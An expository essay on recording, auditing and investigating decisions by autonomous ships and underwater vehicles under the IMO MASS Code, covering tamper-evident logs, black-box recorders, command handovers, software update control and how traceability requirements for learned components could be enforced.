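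The vehicle's and the centre's clocks must also agree. Suppose the centre's log shows that the operator sent "stop" at 02:05:10, and the vessel's log shows that it received the command at 02:05:08. The clocks disagree by at least two seconds, which in a close encounter could determine who is to blame. A submerged AUV cannot correct its clock by satellite as a surface vessel can, and an ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 36 seconds in three weeks. The AUV should record the clock correction whenever it surfaces, so that investigators can adjust the earlier log entries.

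### Keeping the record safe

A company could alter a log after an accident. To make changes detectable, software can give each entry a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous entry's code. If somebody changes entry 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so the vessel should regularly send its latest code to somebody independent. This reveals later changes, but it cannot show that a sensor reading was correct when it was recorded.

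The Code calls for "tamper-proof" storage at the remote centre. Aboard the ship, it calls for means to protect data during an incident and retrieve them afterwards, and it applies the requirements for voyage data recorders to every MASS. Ordinary cargo ships need a recorder only from 3,000 gross tonnage. Current recorders keep 48 hours of data in a capsule that floats free if the ship sinks. But their performance standard predates autonomous navigation and does not cover decisions made by software. It requires microphones on the bridge, where an uncrewed ship would have nobody to record.

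IMO sets a minimum storage period of 30 days. Disk space is hardly an obstacle, since six video streams of 4 megabits per second fill about 8 terabytes in that time. The period seems too short, because victims generally have two years to sue under the 1910 Collision Convention. Shipowners will normally save the data once they know about a collision, but a ship that never detected a wooden boat may not register hitting it. If the boat's owner identifies the ship six weeks later, the evidence may be gone. Companies would do well to copy at least the orders, decisions and commands ashore after each voyage and keep them for two years.

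### When an AUV may not come back

The MASS Code does not cover AUVs, and its 30-day storage period would not help much if it did. At the 6,400 bits per second of the earlier example, basic logs for that period take up only about 2 gigabytes. But as Larbey and colleagues point out, storing data only on the vehicle protects them from remote hackers and also means they can be recovered only if the vehicle is safely retrieved.

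Even a working AUV can be hard to find. In an account of one NOAA expedition, Loeffler, of the University of Texas, writes that an AUV is usually "slightly lost" because underwater navigation is difficult, and that waves often hid the vehicle after it surfaced.

The operator should therefore keep all records from before launch, including the orders, the settings and an exact copy of the software. During the mission, the AUV can send a summary of its current goal, the status of each constraint, its position, its battery level and any faults. The summary fits into 256 bits, which take about a quarter of a second to send at 1,000 bits per second. Sending one every five minutes would take about 74 seconds of transmission a day. These summaries could show that the AUV had reported a leak or broken a limit before it disappeared, but they would not explain a sonar failure.

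The vehicle could also release its recorder in an emergency. A patent, *A Black Box Recorder with Satellite Transmitter (BSAT) for Underwater Vehicles*, describes a sealed unit that an AUV ejects and that transmits its position and vehicle data by satellite. The patent does not show that the device works at sea. Under an ice shelf, where Ran vanished, the unit would float up against the ice and have no signal. On such missions, the operator may have to accept that only the summaries will survive, and consider this when deciding whether to launch.

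### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they considered essential for finding the causes of accidents and establishing accountability. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should store the internal states of any software that checks a robot's actions against ethical rules, which for a maritime robot means the constraint status. How much to record, how often, and how to protect people's privacy remained open questions.

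*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that work among people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should not affect the robot. Each entry includes both the robot's time and the recorder's, in case the two clocks differ. When the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest.

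The draft requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, which is unusual and valuable. But it makes recording the robot's decisions, the reasons for them and all sensor readings optional, so a recorder could comply by storing little more than times and checksums. The checksums are not cryptographic, so they can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate changes. A maritime version would need to make recording the decisions and constraint status compulsory.

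Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested a recorder in a staged accident, which they describe in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In February 2024, volunteers acted out a scuffle between two warehouse workers and a later fall. One worker wore a powered exoskeleton that logged 12 values every second. Two investigators, who did not know the script, then interviewed the participants and examined the log.

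A fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. The investigators saw no arm movement in the remaining data at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague, but without the muscle data they had little confidence in this. They were much more confident about the fall, because every value had dropped to zero. They correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power.

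The paper calls this evidence "unambiguous", which is too strong. The debriefing showed that a row of zeros could also mean a broken recorder, and the paper recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is running. The investigators also warned that logs can be persuasive even though they record only part of what happened.

The exercise is useful because the organisers knew the cause and could check the team's answer. It does not show how much the recorder helped, since no other team investigated the same accident without it. The lead investigator had also co-written the researchers' earlier framework for such investigations. A comparable test at sea could give the log to one team of experienced marine investigators and let another rely only on the witnesses.

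### Who holds command, and who made the earlier decisions

At sea, the accountable person can change several times a day, although the Code allows only one master at a time. The Code recommends that both the ship and the centre display which location has control. Command and control can be held by different people, as when an operator steers while the master remains in charge, so the log should record who has each.

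In a safe handover, the outgoing master offers command, the incoming master reviews the ship, and the software transfers command only when she accepts. If she does not, or if the link fails, the outgoing master keeps command. The log entry for the handover should list open faults, silenced alarms, active permissions and the version of the orders, so that it is clear later which master accepted a faulty radar and which one increased speed.

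The incoming master must also be free to refuse a mission. If a company launches 500 missions without a refusal, its planning may be excellent, or its masters may be afraid to refuse. In a navy, a superior may lawfully override an officer's objection. The record should then name the superior as the person who approved the mission.

The Code's task allocation summary sets out which tasks people and systems perform in normal and emergency conditions. Accountability also requires a record of decisions made before the voyage. It should identify who accepted the sonar's miss rate, who decided that one satellite link was enough and who assigned six ships to one operator, and what evidence each person used. When one of these people leaves, a successor should review the decision and either accept or change it.

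### Control of software updates

An update can change a vehicle's behaviour after everyone has approved the vehicle. Suppose a new version raises the detection rate for ships from 98% to 99% but lowers it for small wooden boats from 95% to 85%. If 99% of the test cases are ships and 1% are small wooden boats, the overall detection rate rises from 97.97% to 98.86%. The supplier could truthfully report an improvement even though the software is now three times as likely to miss a small wooden boat.

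IMO wants companies to re-evaluate the concept of operations when software changes. It also calls for an additional survey after major modifications, including updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. That phrase doesn't mention detection accuracy, so a supplier might argue that an update affecting only accuracy needs no survey. The Code's separate call for testing throughout the software's life supports the opposite view, but a flag state would avoid the argument by adding accuracy to the list.

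The company should repeat its tests for each type of vessel before it accepts a software update, and it should record who approved the change. It should also repeat any check of the mission orders that relied on the old version's abilities. At launch, the vehicle can compare its software's hash with the approved one and not start if they differ. Updates during a mission should be limited to urgent repairs, and the master should be able to restore the previous version.

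### Investigators who are independent

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes the in-house safety teams at airlines and hospitals, which examine near misses and usually play no part in discipline. A company that operates USVs could set up a similar team, since the vessel, its log and the witnesses all survive a near miss.

In their framework, investigators ask of each event whether the accident would still have happened without it. In an invented example, an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to call for help. Using the test, investigators can identify two accidents with different causes and see that the robot contributed only to the second. The test suits maritime cases well. After a collision at sea, investigators could separate the reasons why a USV hit a boat from the reasons why nobody alerted the coastguard.

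One proposal is to include one of the manufacturer's senior engineers in the investigating team, because outsiders may be unable to interpret the data. The engineer's knowledge is necessary, but it would be safer to treat her as an expert witness, because as a member of the team she could influence findings about her own employer. Safety investigators should also have their own copy of the records, and the company needs a separate process for deciding who should face consequences.

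### What these safeguards cost

A false alarm on any constraint can end a mission. If each constraint has a 2% chance of a false alarm per mission, independently of the others, 10 constraints will stop about 18% of missions and 30 will stop about 45%. People who lose that many surveys will be tempted to loosen the limits. A vehicle should abort automatically only when people or the environment are in danger, and continue with reduced functions when only its equipment or data are at risk.

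Alerts take attention that operators need for taking over. If an operator supervises six ships, each ship produces ten alerts an hour and each alert takes 20 seconds, she spends a third of her time on alerts. The Code recommends no more than one alert per situation where practicable. A company could also remove alerts that never lead to action, provided that the log still records the events that triggered them.

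Detailed logs also create risks. A UUV's log could reveal where a navy patrols and what its sonar can detect. Larbey and colleagues recommend encryption, partly because somebody who captured a vehicle could otherwise modify its software or copy its design. But if only the operating unit holds the key, it can also stop investigators from reading the log. A navy could give a second key to a military investigator outside the chain of command. Encryption does not hide the fact that a vehicle is transmitting, so on some missions a commander may have to choose between keeping the vehicle hidden and transmitting evidence.

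Cameras on a civilian USV film fishermen and swimmers, and recordings in the centre capture the operators' voices and mistakes. The company can delete most images after a set period and keep those taken around the time of an incident. It should also promise not to use the recordings for routine performance reviews, because operators who expect such reviews have a reason to discuss problems away from the microphones.

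### Is "auditable and traceable" specific enough to enforce?

Paragraph 10.5 of the Code applies to everyone who develops, deploys or operates the software, so it covers the supplier as well as the shipowner. All of them should have arrangements for oversight, audit and due diligence, and the software should be "auditable and traceable" to them. After a collision, this would make it hard for a supplier to deny that the software was its own.

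Tracing a program to a company is much easier than tracing a decision to a person. The paragraph does not specify who carries out the audit, how often, against what standard, or whether the auditor may see the supplier's test data. A supplier with a version number and an annual certificate could plausibly claim to comply. The flag state can refuse to certify the ship, but it may have no direct power over a software company in another country.

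The wording is harder to apply to learned components. Under paragraph 10.4, software should be explainable in all its decision-making. Taken literally, that could exclude a neural network that recognises boats, since nobody can inspect one like a list of rules. A supplier can meet the paragraph's two further expectations, that relevant staff have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and that its methods and data sources are auditable.

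Under paragraph 10.7, the system should have indicators that let operators verify its accuracy at any time. An indicator can easily show that detection software is running, but the operator needs a separate source of information, such as a camera, to find out that the software has missed a boat.

*E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking the ethics of AI systems, breaks traceability down into more exact requirements. Developers should document a system's training and test data and confirm that the test data resemble what the system will meet in use. An auditor could then ask how many wooden boats at night were in the test. If there were only 12 and the software detected them all, its true miss rate could still be above 20%.

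*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes recording a learned component's inputs and outputs throughout its life, with an explanation of how each measurement was obtained, so that outsiders can judge the evidence. Its worked example uses inputs of only seven numbers and tests 5,000 variations to estimate which ones mattered. The method would be much harder to apply to a ship's camera-based lookout, because a camera image contains millions of numbers.

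Standards could also help. According to the University of the West of England's *Responsible robots*, Winfield led the development of IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test. The Code's chapter on software refers to several technical standards, but not this one.

As it stands, a flag state could use paragraph 10.5 against a supplier that keeps no records, but probably not against one that keeps poor records. It could fix this without waiting for the binding code, because the approval process lets it agree evaluation criteria with the company and attach conditions to operations. For a learned component, these could include:

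- the exact version on board, and a saved copy after every change if it continues to learn;
- the name of the person at the supplier who approved its release;
- test results for each type of vessel, by day and night;
- enough recorded input to run any disputed decision again;
- a contract that gives the owner and investigators access to all of this.

An inspector could then choose a decision from last month's log and ask the supplier to reproduce it. If the same software and radar data produce a different decision, and the supplier cannot explain why, the component should fail the audit.
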